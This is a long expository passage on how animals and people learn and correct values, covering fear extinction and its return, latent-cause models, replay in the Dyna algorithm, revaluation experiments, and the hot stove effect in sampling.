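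Another option is to keep error correction and let part of what the animal learned fade. In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022), the negative weights from extinction decay with time, so the old response gradually reappears. Unusually, the model predicts that waiting should restore less fear in a different box than in the extinction box, because moving the rat has already removed the inhibition tied to the extinction box. When the paper came out, its authors knew of no experiment that had tested this.

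### Inferring a hidden cause

David Redish and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a learner first classifies its situation and then learns a value for it. Their model compares the place, cue, reward and time since the last reward with stored prototypes. If nothing matches, the model creates a new situation with a value of zero. A run of negative errors makes it more likely to do so. During extinction, the animal learns about the new situation, and the old one keeps its value.

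Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), adopted the idea but found two problems with the model. It starts a new situation at zero, so it cannot explain why a rat freezes in a third box. It also has trouble with latent inhibition, in which an animal that has often heard a tone without consequences is slow to learn that the tone predicts something. This effect is weaker if the later training happens in a different place, so animals seem to separate situations even when the errors are positive.

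Their own model treats the problem as statistical inference. The learner assumes that each trial has a latent cause, a hidden situation that it infers to explain why outcomes have changed. After t trials, and before it looks at the next one, it assigns these probabilities:

P(old cause k) = Nₖ / (t + c)

P(new cause) = c / (t + c)

Nₖ is the number of earlier trials the learner attributes to cause k, and c sets how readily it assumes a new cause. The learner then multiplies each probability by how well that cause explains what happened on the trial, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the 2017 model, each cause has its own value for the cue, and an error changes each value in proportion to the probability that its cause was active.

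A simplified example combines the two models. A cue has brought a reward of 10 on each of ten trials, and the learner attributes all ten to one cause. With c = 1, the probability before the eleventh trial is 10/11 for the old cause and 1/11 for a new one. Under the old cause, rewards vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Under a new cause, any reward from 0 to 20 is equally likely. The learning rate is 0.25.

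| Reward on trial 11 | Error under the old cause | Probability of the old cause | Old value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 96% | 9.52 |
| 5 | −5 | 64% | 9.20 |
| 4 | −6 | 31% | 9.54 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.01% | 10.00 |

The largest error has the least effect on the old value. A learner with a single value and the ordinary rule would cut its estimate from 10 to 7.5 after a missing reward. This learner almost certainly assigns the trial to a new cause, so the old value stays at 10. The two causes are equally likely at an error of about 5.4. If the reward shrinks slowly enough to keep the errors below this, the learner keeps updating the old value instead of starting a new one.

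The 2017 model also explains spontaneous recovery. It replaces the count Nₖ with a sum in which each earlier trial is weighted by 1 divided by the time since it happened. Suppose a rat has ten trials with shock and, 24 hours later, ten without. One hour after extinction, the shock trials are 25 hours old and the others are 1 hour old. The probability of the original cause is then about 4 per cent, ignoring the possibility of a third cause. After 30 days, the two sets of trials are almost the same age, and the probability is 49 per cent. If the value is 10 under the original cause and 0 under the second, the prediction rises from 0.4 to 4.9, although neither value has changed.

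Young animals, and animals with hippocampal damage before training, do not show this dependence on context in renewal or latent inhibition. Gershman and colleagues suggest that these animals have a limited ability to infer new causes. An animal limited to one cause would have to edit the old value during extinction. But *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf in aging mice* cites evidence that hippocampal damage can abolish renewal but spare reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, can abolish reinstatement but spare renewal and spontaneous recovery. If a failure to infer new causes were the whole explanation, all three effects should disappear together.

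### Opposing memories in fruit flies

The animal could also store the bad outcome as a separate memory of opposite sign and add it to the old one. Separate p and n weights, such as those the D1 and D2 pathways may provide, would allow this. Johannes Felsenberg, Scott Waddell and colleagues found evidence for such a system in fruit flies, whose odour memories depend on a brain region called the mushroom body. Different groups of dopamine neurons there signal reward and punishment.

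In a 2018 study, flies first learned to avoid an odour paired with electric shocks, and then met the odour without shocks. Extinction required dopamine neurons that signal reward, which suggests that the flies remembered the absence of shock as something good. Imaging showed traces of the bad memory and the new good one in different parts of the mushroom body's output network. Neurons further along combined the two, so the flies stopped avoiding the odour even though the original memory remained. The same group had reported in 2017 that extinguishing the memory of an odour paired with sugar required dopamine neurons that signal punishment.

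The fly experiments locate the two memories, which a latent-cause model is not designed to do. But summing the two memories does not by itself explain why the older one prevails after a delay or in another place, unless the newer one fades or depends on context. The two explanations are compatible, because an animal could infer a new cause and store what it learns under that cause as an opposing memory.

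Extinction may also erase part of the old memory. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024) describes conflicting evidence. Some studies found that extinction reversed the changes in connections that accompanied fear learning, while others found that it inhibited the fear memory without dismantling it. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* notes that responses usually return only in part, and takes this as a sign that the old memory has weakened. The evidence from connections is more convincing, because a response can return only in part even when the old value is fully intact, as in the example above, where it returned to half its former strength after 30 days.

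### Making the change gradual

If large errors keep the old value from being erased, small errors should gradually erase it. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, using rats that had received three pairings of a tone and a shock. The next day, every rat heard the tone 24 times. The standard group received no more shocks. In the gradual group, shocks came with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the gaps between them grew longer. In the reverse group, they came with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the gaps grew shorter. The two schedules differ only in whether one shock came with tone 3 or tone 13, so the reverse group is a very close control.

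One experiment tested for spontaneous recovery after 30 days. In the other, the rats received two shocks without the tone the day after extinction and were tested for reinstatement a day later. An observer who did not know which group each rat was in timed how long it froze during the tone.

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
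| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The reinstatement result is strong for an experiment with 8 to 12 rats per group. The two shocks raised freezing by 41 points in the standard group and 6 in the gradual group. Learning that safe tones can follow a shock does not easily explain this difference, because rats in the reverse group had the same opportunity to learn this and their fear came back.

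The result for spontaneous recovery is weaker. Freezing in the standard group rose by only 4 points, so there was little recovery to prevent, and much of the difference between the groups comes from the 8-point fall in the gradual group. In a *Corrigendum* (2021), Gershman, Jones and colleagues removed a rat with no data for the final test. They also reported that both groups given shocks during extinction froze more the next day than at the end of extinction, while the standard group did not. The gradual group therefore did worse than the standard group after a day and better after a month. Its main advantage over the other two groups remained after the correction.

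Later studies varied the strength of the shock instead of its frequency. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024) reports that rats showed less spontaneous recovery and reinstatement when the shock grew weaker step by step over several days. Neither weaker shocks in a jumbled order nor an abrupt switch to the weakest shock helped. The procedure also failed in a different place or when it began several days after training. This fits the idea of latent causes, since a new place or a long gap would already suggest a new cause. But in an earlier study, Kehoe and White gradually weakened the unpleasant stimulus for rabbits and still found spontaneous recovery.

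The evidence in people is more limited. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses* (2024) tested whether gradual extinction prevents renewal. At the end of extinction, people in the gradual group still expected the shock and still responded more to the cue that had predicted it. The test was inconclusive because there was no extinguished response that could return. A schedule gradual enough to avoid suggesting a new cause may be too gradual to eliminate the fear in one session.

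### Reminders before extinction

A much shorter procedure, which came out of research on reconsolidation, seemed to rewrite fear memories without a gradual schedule. Reconsolidation is the idea that retrieving a memory makes it unstable for a few hours until the brain stores it again. In 1968, Misanin and colleagues gave rats an electroconvulsive shock a day after the rats had learned to fear a cue. The shock reduced their later fear only if they met the cue again just before it. In 2000, Nader and colleagues got a similar result by blocking protein production in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear.

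Marie Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that extinction training could replace the drug. Rats that heard the tone once and then had extinction training within six hours showed no later return of fear. This was puzzling because a single tone without a shock is itself an extinction trial, so the procedure is ordinary extinction with a pause after the first trial. In the 2017 model by Gershman and colleagues, the first tone gives the learner evidence that the original cause is active again, which allows the following trials to change the old value.

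Daniela Schiller and colleagues applied the procedure to people in 2010. Participants saw blue and yellow squares, and received a mild shock to the wrist on 37.5 per cent of the trials showing one of the colours. The next day, one group saw that colour once ten minutes before extinction, a second group saw it six hours before, and a third had no reminder. The researchers measured fear by skin conductance, which rises with sweating. A day later, fear had returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group. A year later, shocks without the squares brought fear back only in the same two groups.

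Other laboratories obtained mixed results. *Are fear memories erasable?* reports two experiments in which a reminder did not stop fear from returning. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto found a small to moderate benefit for human fear memories, no significant benefit for animal fear memories, and a large benefit for animal reward memories. Smaller studies tended to show larger effects, which is often a sign that null results have gone unpublished.

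In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) ran a direct replication, and the journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. They recruited 246 people and ended up with 62 in the reminder group and 62 in the group without a reminder. Groups of this size gave them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the average benefit in the human studies from the meta-analysis. They measured the difference in skin response between the two colours, scaled to each person's response to the shock.

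Fear came back in both groups. From the last extinction trial to the first trial the next day, the difference rose by 0.21 with a reminder and 0.16 without one (p = 0.35), so recovery was slightly greater in the group the reminder was supposed to protect. After four shocks without the squares, it rose by 0.22 with a reminder and 0.21 without one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first comparison excludes a benefit of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with the 0.73 found in Schiller's experiment.

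The replication also exposed problems in the original report. When Chalkia and colleagues applied its published rules for excluding participants, they lost far more people than the report had led them to expect. Schiller and her co-authors then supplied different criteria, and in a 2018 correction they said that the exclusions had been based on judgements about the quality of each person's data. Even the revised criteria do not match the data, since three people who failed them were kept in and nine who met them were left out. Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the original data in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* and found that the difference between the groups depended on the judgements about data quality.

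Chalkia's study excluded 97 people because they did not meet the criteria for learning or extinguishing the fear, so its result may not apply to everyone. But it used the corrected version of Schiller's criteria, and there is no obvious reason why the exclusions would hide a benefit in those who remained.

Newer human experiments suggest that a reminder may reduce fear by some means other than rewriting the memory. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports a loss of fear soon after the procedure that was not specific to the cue in the reminder. Rewriting a single memory should have affected only the fear of that cue. In one experiment with 75 adults, the loss depended on normal activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in cognitive control. The authors suggest that people were suppressing the fear, but a reviewer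 objected in comments published with the study that the authors had not tested this explanation.

### Why occasional reward slows extinction

The usual rule also makes the wrong prediction about rewards that come only some of the time. A cue that always brings a reward of 10 has a value of 10, and a cue that brings it half the time has a value of 5. The lower value is closer to zero, so the response to the unreliable cue should disappear sooner once the rewards stop. After long training, however, animals usually keep responding to the unreliable cue for longer, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

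In *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards* (2014), Song and Fellous offered ten rats food pellets from tweezers on 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of trials. They then presented the tweezers empty until the rat ignored them five times in a row. After this fairly short training, the rats kept responding to the empty tweezers longest when half the trials had brought food. The pattern was similar whether the researchers held the number of trials or the number of pellets constant, so the number of rewards does not explain the pattern.

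To reproduce the result, Song and Fellous added a signal called arousal, which controls the learning rate. When extinction begins, arousal equals the reward probability that the rat has learned. A rat that has always found food in the tweezers is more surprised to find them empty than a rat that has found food half the time, so it learns faster.

A simplified version with constant arousal shows the effect. Suppose the full reward is 10, the basic learning rate is 0.25, and the rat gives up once the value falls below 2.

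| Reward probability | Starting value | Trials to give up, fixed learning rate | Trials to give up, learning rate multiplied by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 6 |

With a fixed learning rate, a higher probability of food always slows extinction. If the learning rate depends on that probability, the rat that found food half the time persists longest. Responding to the 25 per cent cue still stops sooner because the cue's value started close to the threshold.

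To do this, the learner has to store something besides the value. A cue that always gives a reward of 5 and a cue that gives 10 half the time have the same value, but a missing reward is much more informative after the reliable cue. Song and Fellous's model stores the probability of reward. They set this probability by hand at the start of extinction, so the model shows what effect the information would have but not how the rat acquires it. The 2007 model by Redish and colleagues uses the time since the last reward instead. After irregular rewards, a gap of several trials is familiar, so the learner takes longer to recognise extinction as a new situation.

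A latent-cause learner can do the same by storing how often each cause brings reward. If a cue is rewarded half the time, five misses in a row have a probability of 1 in 32, which is unusual but possible under the old cause. If it has always been rewarded, even two misses are strong evidence of a new cause. Gershman and colleagues therefore predict that when training includes only occasional shocks or rewards, extinction should resemble training, so it should change the old value and the response should return less afterwards. The human experiments on reminders give this prediction little support. A shock accompanied the coloured square on only 37.5 per cent of its trials, and fear still came back within a day in both of Chalkia's groups. However, neither group was trained with a shock on every trial, so the recovery might have been even greater after more reliable training.

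## Correcting a value without meeting the outcome again

Extinction is slow because the animal has to meet the cue many times without the expected outcome. People can often revise a value with much less experience. Suppose someone walks to a bakery every morning, from the corner to the queue and then to the counter. One day a friend drops them at the counter, and the bread is stale. The next morning they will probably hesitate at the corner, although nothing bad has ever happened there.

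The temporal-difference rule does not predict this. The stale loaf lowers only V(counter), so V(queue) and V(corner) stay high until the person walks the route again. Even then, the first walk does not change V(corner), because V(queue) is still high when the person gets from the corner to the queue.

### How replay carries a correction backwards

In 1990, Richard Sutton proposed an algorithm called Dyna that solves this problem with replay, the reactivation of stored or imagined experience. A Dyna agent keeps value estimates and also a model of the world, which records where each action leads and what reward follows. It chooses actions by the value estimates alone. Between real steps, it trains those estimates on simulated ones:

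1. Pick a remembered state and action at random.
2. Use the model to generate the next state and the reward.
3. Compute the prediction error as if the step had really happened.
4. Update the value estimate, and start again.

In the bakery example, let good bread be worth 10, with no discounting and a learning rate of 0.5, so each place starts with a value of 10. The stale loaf gives a reward of 0, which halves V(counter) to 5, and the model now predicts a reward of 0 there. The person then stays at home. Each round of replay in the table updates the counter, the queue and the corner, in that order.

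| Event | V(corner) | V(queue) | V(counter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stale loaf | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one real visit to the counter | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| After 1 round of replay | 8.1 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| After 3 rounds | 4.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first round, the simulated step from the queue leads to a counter now worth 2.5, so δ = 0 + 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 and V(queue) falls to 6.25. The update to V(corner) then uses this lower value. If the rounds ran forwards instead, from the corner to the counter, V(corner) would still be 6.9 after three rounds. A variant called prioritised sweeping therefore starts where the surprise happened and works backwards.

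Replay moves value estimates towards the model's predictions, which may be wrong. If the model averaged all past rewards, it would predict 9.1 after ten good loaves and one stale one, and replay would push V(counter) back up. Many artificial agents replay stored experiences instead of using a model. *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics* traces this method to Long-Ji Lin's work in the 1990s. These agents would still have the good loaves in their stores, so they may need to give newer data more weight.

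### Revaluation in people

In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), Gershman, Markman and Otto looked for signs of Dyna in human choices. In their first experiment, 119 students chose between two images on a black screen. Image A led to a green screen and image B to a blue one. Once the students had learned this, they made 20 choices on the black screen, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1. Most came to prefer A. They then made choices only on the green and blue screens, where the best image paid 2 cents on green and 25 cents on blue. Finally, they returned to the black screen for 10 choices without feedback.

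A temporal-difference learner would still prefer A, because it has never gone from B to the 25 cents in one run. A perfect planner would also prefer A, because the last ten choices paid only for the black screen. In a Dyna learner, replay would raise the value of B towards 26 cents, compared with 4 cents for A. The learner would then switch to B, because its values cannot take into account that the final round stops after one step. The switch would be a mistake in this round, even though replay had spread the new information correctly.

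Some students also had to count high-pitched tones, which uses working memory and should leave less capacity for replay. The table shows how often people chose B before and after they learned about the later rewards.

| When some people counted tones | Without counting | With counting |
|---|---|---|
| While learning the later rewards, 30 trials | 12% → 56% | 11% → 41% |
| The same, in a second experiment | 12% → 53% | 13% → 33% |
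| While learning the later rewards, 50 trials | 11% → 45% | 10% → 54% |
| During the final choices | 17% → 55% | 12% → 46% |
| During the final choices, with clearer instructions | 10% → 46% | 8% → 48% |

In the first experiment, counting during learning reduced the shift towards B by about 0.37 standard deviations, which was only just significant. The reduction disappeared with 50 trials. In another experiment, everyone counted during learning, and some people then rested for three minutes while listening to piano music. Choices of B rose by 43 points in this group and by 28 in a group that had no rest. Counting during the final choices made no detectable difference, which suggests that people had updated their values beforehand instead of planning as they chose.

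Forgetting could also explain the rest result. Most groups ended near 50 per cent, as they would if they had forgotten which image paid more, and a three-minute rest gives people time to forget. Forgetting does not easily explain why counting reduced the shift, but the experiment had no control group whose later rewards gave them no reason to switch.

In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018), twenty-four people in a brain scanner played thieves who searched buildings for money. In two of each person's four rounds, the later rewards changed so that the best first move reversed. In the other two, the average rewards stayed the same. People switched their first move by an average of about one standard deviation when the rewards had changed and showed no overall shift when they had not, whereas forgetting would have affected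 both kinds of round.

The first picture in each round was a face and the later ones were scenes, or the reverse. While people learned the new rewards, they saw only the later pictures, with three 30-second rests, so brain activity typical of the first picture's category during these rests suggested that they were recalling the start of the round. People with more of this activity changed their choices more (ρ = 0.54). This relationship was absent in rounds where the rewards did not change (ρ = −0.13), and the two correlations differed significantly (P = 0.023). Activity related to the first picture was strongest in the first rest after a change and declined as prediction errors shrank, as prioritised sweeping would predict.

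With 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The scanner could detect only "face" or "scene", not a sequence of places. People who were trying harder might have used the rests to work out the new route deliberately, which would produce the same correlation without automatic replay.

Liu, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *Experience replay is associated with efficient non-local learning*, used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields quickly enough to follow a sequence. *Neural Replay in Representation, Learning and Planning* (Liu, 2020) describes the design, which had three starting points with two paths each. Every path passed through three pictures to one of two shared endings, and the chance of reward at each ending drifted over time. A reward at the end of one path therefore also gave the person information about the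 two other paths that led to the same ending, which they had not just taken.

After a reward, people's brain activity ran backwards through the paths they had not taken, at about 160 milliseconds per picture. Backwards was also the efficient direction in the bakery example. Replay and learning both favoured the paths where an update would be most useful. *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (Mattar and Daw, 2018) had proposed a theory of which memories an agent should access to improve its later decisions. In the version Liu tested, a memory's priority is need multiplied by gain. Need is how often the person will face that choice again, and gain is how much extra reward the update would bring by improving the choice. For example, one of Liu's starting points came up on 50 per cent of trials and another on 17 per cent. If an update would gain 2 pence per visit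 at the common one and 4 pence at the rare one, the priorities would be 0.50 × 2 = 1.0 and 0.17 × 4 = 0.68, so the common one should be replayed first.

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) offers an explanation that does not involve calculating values. In its simulation, a reward strengthens memories, and during rest the context of the rewarded item reactivates the sequences that lead to that item. The model then favours untried paths to the rewarded ending simply because they are easier to retrieve. An experiment in which an ending becomes worse could help distinguish between the explanations, because recalling a path more easily would not by itself make people avoid it.

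People's choices may also fail to show whether a value has been updated. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) found retrospective updates in people's ratings of the options' value that did not appear in their choices. There is some evidence from rats that hippocampal activity matters for behaviour. Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, recorded replays of an efficient path that the rats had never used, and found that they needed learning-related activity in the hippocampus to settle into a stable route.

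### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the rats' bodily state instead of the outcome. Whenever a particular lever slid into the cage, the rats received a squirt of water far saltier than seawater, and they learned to turn away from that lever. Another lever came before sugar water. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, without any salt, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, much as they did the sugar lever.

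These rats had only ever found the salt unpleasant. A temporal-difference learner would have stored a negative value for the lever and kept avoiding the lever until it tasted salt in the new state. Dyna would not help, because its model would be built from those same unpleasant experiences, and replaying them would confirm the old value.

The rats may have recomputed the value from the state of their bodies. On this explanation, the lever makes the rat expect a salty taste, and an inborn circuit sets the value of that taste according to the body's sodium level. If strong salt is worth −10 to a normal rat and +10 to one short of sodium, the value changes sign without any new learning. The lever must carry information about which outcome is coming, because scaling a stored value of −10 up or down would never make it positive.

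Another possibility is that the rat plans by imagining the salt in its mouth and using its reward function to compute how good that would be now. This requires more than a record of past rewards, because the reward function has to evaluate an outcome that the rat has only imagined. If brains could do this freely, people and animals could correct many values without any new experience.

The rats' behaviour fits the planning explanation less well. The salt had always come whatever they did, so a planner that wanted salt would have no reason to approach the lever or nibble it. Animals often approach and nibble cues for food in the same way, which suggests that the lever itself had become attractive.

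### When the animal has to taste the outcome first

Experiments on actions also count against a planner with free access to the reward function. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were then tested while full. The rats get no food during the test, so they cannot learn from eating it then. They press less when full only if they have previously eaten that food while full. Likewise, rats that learned to press while full press more when hungry only if they have eaten the food while hungry.

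Dickinson and Balleine called this incentive learning. The rat seems to know that pressing the lever brings food, but it relies on a stored value for how good the food is, and only tasting the food updates that value for the new state. The rat can then apply the new value to the lever without pressing it again. The need to taste the food fits the idea that agents learn about rewards only by receiving them.

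The contrast with the salt experiment may reflect a difference between cues and actions. An inborn circuit could immediately change how attractive a cue is, while deliberate actions depend on learned values. But sodium may also be a special case. In 1968, Krieckhaus and Wolf reported that rats that had pressed a lever for salty water while thirsty pressed it more once they were short of sodium, even though pressing produced nothing during the test. Because sodium shortage is dangerous and salt has a distinctive taste, evolution may have provided a shortcut for sodium that doesn't exist for most foods.

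After long practice, an animal can keep performing an action even after experiencing that its outcome has become bad. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment by Adams (1982) in which rats pressed a lever for sugar and then became ill after eating the sugar in a separate session. Moderately trained rats later pressed less, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. This is hard for Dyna to explain, because replay between sessions should have lowered the estimated value of pressing the lever to reflect the sugar's lower value. Perhaps the brain replays well-practised actions too rarely, or the habit depends on connections that replay does not change.

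### Whether dopamine also teaches the model

All these methods except the ordinary temporal-difference rule need some knowledge of what leads to what. The brain has to learn this too, often before any reward is involved. Rats can learn that neutral cue A comes before neutral cue B, and if B later predicts food, they look for food when they meet A. Psychologists call this sensory preconditioning. It is like the bakery problem, except that the animal learns the sequence before any part of it has been rewarded.

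In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the striatum of 14 rats during this kind of learning. Cue A came before B, and C before D, with no food. Every cue raised dopamine at first, but the response then shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not. A signal that reflected only reward should not have differed between the two pairs.

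Novelty could explain the general decline, but two further tests make it a poor explanation for the difference. When the experimenters reversed the order in five other rats, so that B came first, the response to B and D returned at once, although these cues were as familiar as before. In six more rats, they swapped the second cues, so that A came before D and C before B, and dopamine rose again between one and three seconds after the second cue began. The rats must have learned which cue to expect, not just that another cue would follow.

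Next, the rats learned that B brought food and D did not. In the final test, all six control rats checked the food port more during A than during C. For this test, the researchers switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, in eight other rats. These rats still checked the port more during B than during D, but not clearly more during A than during C. If they had already given A a value while learning about B, switching off the region during the test should have spared that value, unless they needed the region to retrieve it. The result therefore suggests that the control rats inferred A's value during the test, whereas the students' choices seemed to depend on earlier updates.

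Dopamine responses did not clearly reflect this inferred value. In the control rats, responses to A and C were similar (P = 0.33), although the rats behaved differently towards A and C, and dopamine neurons had fired more to A in earlier recordings. Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the response to A (P = 0.043), so part of that response probably came from inference, but the evidence is weak because the groups had only six and eight rats.

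The evidence that dopamine helps to build the model is stronger. Costa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changing the activity of dopamine neurons with light changed what rats learned about pairs of neutral cues. Those experiments left open the possibility that dopamine merely permits learning, but the new recordings show that the dopamine signal follows the errors. A burst cannot specify what the animal failed to predict, so other cells have to supply the identity of the cue. Something also has to stop the burst from giving neutral cues a value as if they were rewards, because the rats rarely checked the food port during the first stage and did not distinguish between the cues.

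### Being told

People can also add a link to their model from what someone tells them. Suppose a guest reaches for what looks like a cookie and the host says that it is a bar of soap. The guest stops before any taste has produced a prediction error, because they already know what soap tastes like and the host's words connect the object to that taste. The correction depends on this prior knowledge, so a warning that the object is made of an unfamiliar substance would help much less.

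For the cookie learner, the words add a feature, "soap". If a real cookie has a value of 10 and "soap" has a weight of −12, the soap cookie has a value of −2, and real cookies are still worth 10. But the soap cookie still has the feature "cookie", so it may keep some of its appeal.

Human behaviour suggests that knowing the true outcome does not fully cancel the value carried over from a thing's appearance. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) found that people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was fudge. They were also less willing to drink sugar water from a bottle labelled as cyanide, even though they had seen the sugar go in and had applied the label themselves.

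Instructions work better on some fears than on others. In *Effects of Instruction on Acquisition and Extinction of Electrodermal Responses to Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, Hugdahl and Öhman (1977) told people that no more shocks would come. The skin response to neutral pictures soon disappeared, but the response to pictures of snakes and spiders persisted. *Instructed Knowledge Shapes Feedback-Driven Aversive Learning* (Atlas, Doll and colleagues, 2016) reports that when people were told which cue now predicted a shock, responses in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex followed the instruction, while responses in the amygdala followed experience.

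In the last experiment, Gershman and colleagues told the students choosing between images A and B that their pay in the final round would not depend on later choices, which made A the better option. The students still chose B nearly half the time, about as often as those who weren't told this. Some may have misunderstood the instruction. But if replay had already raised their estimate of B's value, the instruction gave them no new experience that could lower it, so they would have had to disregard that estimate at every choice.

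## Errors that people never put to the test

Replay can spread a correction only after something has revealed the mistake. Often nothing does, because people use the same value estimates to decide what to try. People who expect too much of a restaurant find out when they eat there, but those who expect too little stay away and never learn that the food is good.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

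Suppose a woman eats lunch out every day. Lunch at the café is always worth 5. At the restaurant, half the lunches are worth 12 and half are worth 0, so the average is 6. She goes wherever her estimate is higher, has a learning rate of 0.25, and starts with accurate estimates of 5 and 6.

If her first restaurant lunch is bad, her estimate falls from 6 to 4.5, which is below 5, so she switches to the café and never goes back. If the first lunch is good, her estimate rises to 7.5, and she will then switch if the next two lunches are bad. Among many people like her, half would stop going to the restaurant after one visit, 69 per cent within four visits and 80 per cent within seven. Eventually they all would, because four bad lunches in a row bring even the highest possible estimate below 5.

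The learning rule does not penalise risk, yet these people all end up choosing a certain 5 over a gamble that averages 6, which an observer might mistake for a dislike of risk. Denrell and March offer this kind of learning as an alternative to the usual explanations of risk aversion and resistance to change, which appeal to people's character or culture.

Overestimates don't last in the same way. If the good lunches were worth only 8, the restaurant would average 4, and a woman who started with an estimate of 6 would be too optimistic. She would keep going there until the bad lunches brought her estimate below 5, then switch to the café, which this time would be the better choice. The cookie learner's value for Joe was also too high, but Joe ate whether or not the learner approached him, so the learner kept getting evidence.

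A learner must survive a mistake to correct the estimate behind it. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that learning may fail to correct either kind of error in animals whose surroundings people have changed quickly. An animal that eats poisoned bait because it looks like food may not live to revise its estimate.

The same bias arises when learners still choose an option but do so less often when they think it is worse, a case to which Denrell extends the theory in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose a restaurant's lunches are always worth 6, but one customer starts with an estimate of 7.5 and another with 4.5. The first goes every day and the second every tenth day. After ten days, their estimates are about 6.1 and 4.9. Their average estimate, which was correct at the start, is now about half a point too low.

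Yet Rich and Gureckis (2015) acknowledge in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the simple version of the hot stove effect, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. One reason may be that people value information. If the woman has hundreds of lunches ahead of her, she gives up little by returning to the restaurant a few times to find out whether her first visit was typical. An artificial agent that learns from a fixed record cannot gather new evidence in this way.

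### Good beans that nobody eats

The effect may be stronger when a bad experience with one thing puts people off others that resemble it. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied this with a computer game in which 88 students had to survive on a planet of beans. The beans varied in shape, from round to oblong, and in number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, eating a bad one took away 10, and each turn used up one. Students who refused a bean did not find out what it would have done.

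The students saw 36 beans three times each. No simple rule, such as "eat the round ones", separated good beans from bad, so the students had to learn about small groups of similar beans. During the game they learned to avoid bad beans, but they ate good beans no more often at the end than at the beginning. Afterwards they correctly classified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones.

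They also judged beans they had never seen. When a new bean resembled a good bean and a bad one equally, they called it bad about 61 per cent of the time. This was partly because they had learned the bad beans better, but the tendency remained after statistical adjustment for that difference.

A second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether missing feedback was responsible. Half the students were told what every bean would have done, even when they refused it. They learned good and bad beans equally well, which makes it unlikely that bad outcomes are more memorable. Full feedback did not improve overall accuracy, but students without it made more of their mistakes about good beans.

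Students who received full feedback still tended to call new beans bad, so missing feedback cannot explain this tendency. Fazio and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to a new thing's resemblance to something bad than to its resemblance to something good. If so, a person can have accurate values for everything they have tried and still avoid too many new things.

In two other experiments, Fazio and colleagues changed how willing people were to take risks. In one, one group gained 10 points for each good bean and lost 2 for each bad one, while another gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73 per cent of the beans and the second accepted 63 per cent. The gap between learning about bad beans and good beans was smaller in the first group. Again, there was no detectable difference in overall accuracy.

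In the last experiment, 75 students read a note, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes recommended these beans and others warned against them, and either kind of advice could be true or false. Students who wrongly believed the beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as students who had received a correct warning. Those who wrongly believed the beans were bad mostly kept avoiding them through all 15 encounters, and did much worse than the other groups on the final test.

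Being told about an outcome can therefore create an error that experience never corrects, but the message has to be believable. In an earlier version of the experiment, a milder note that no second player endorsed had no overall effect. Only the students who acted on the note at first, about half of them, had more trouble overcoming a false warning than a false recommendation.

### How ignoring a feature keeps people from noticing it

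The woman at the café got a bad lunch by chance. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) study a persistent error that can arise even when outcomes involve no chance. They call such stable false beliefs learning traps.

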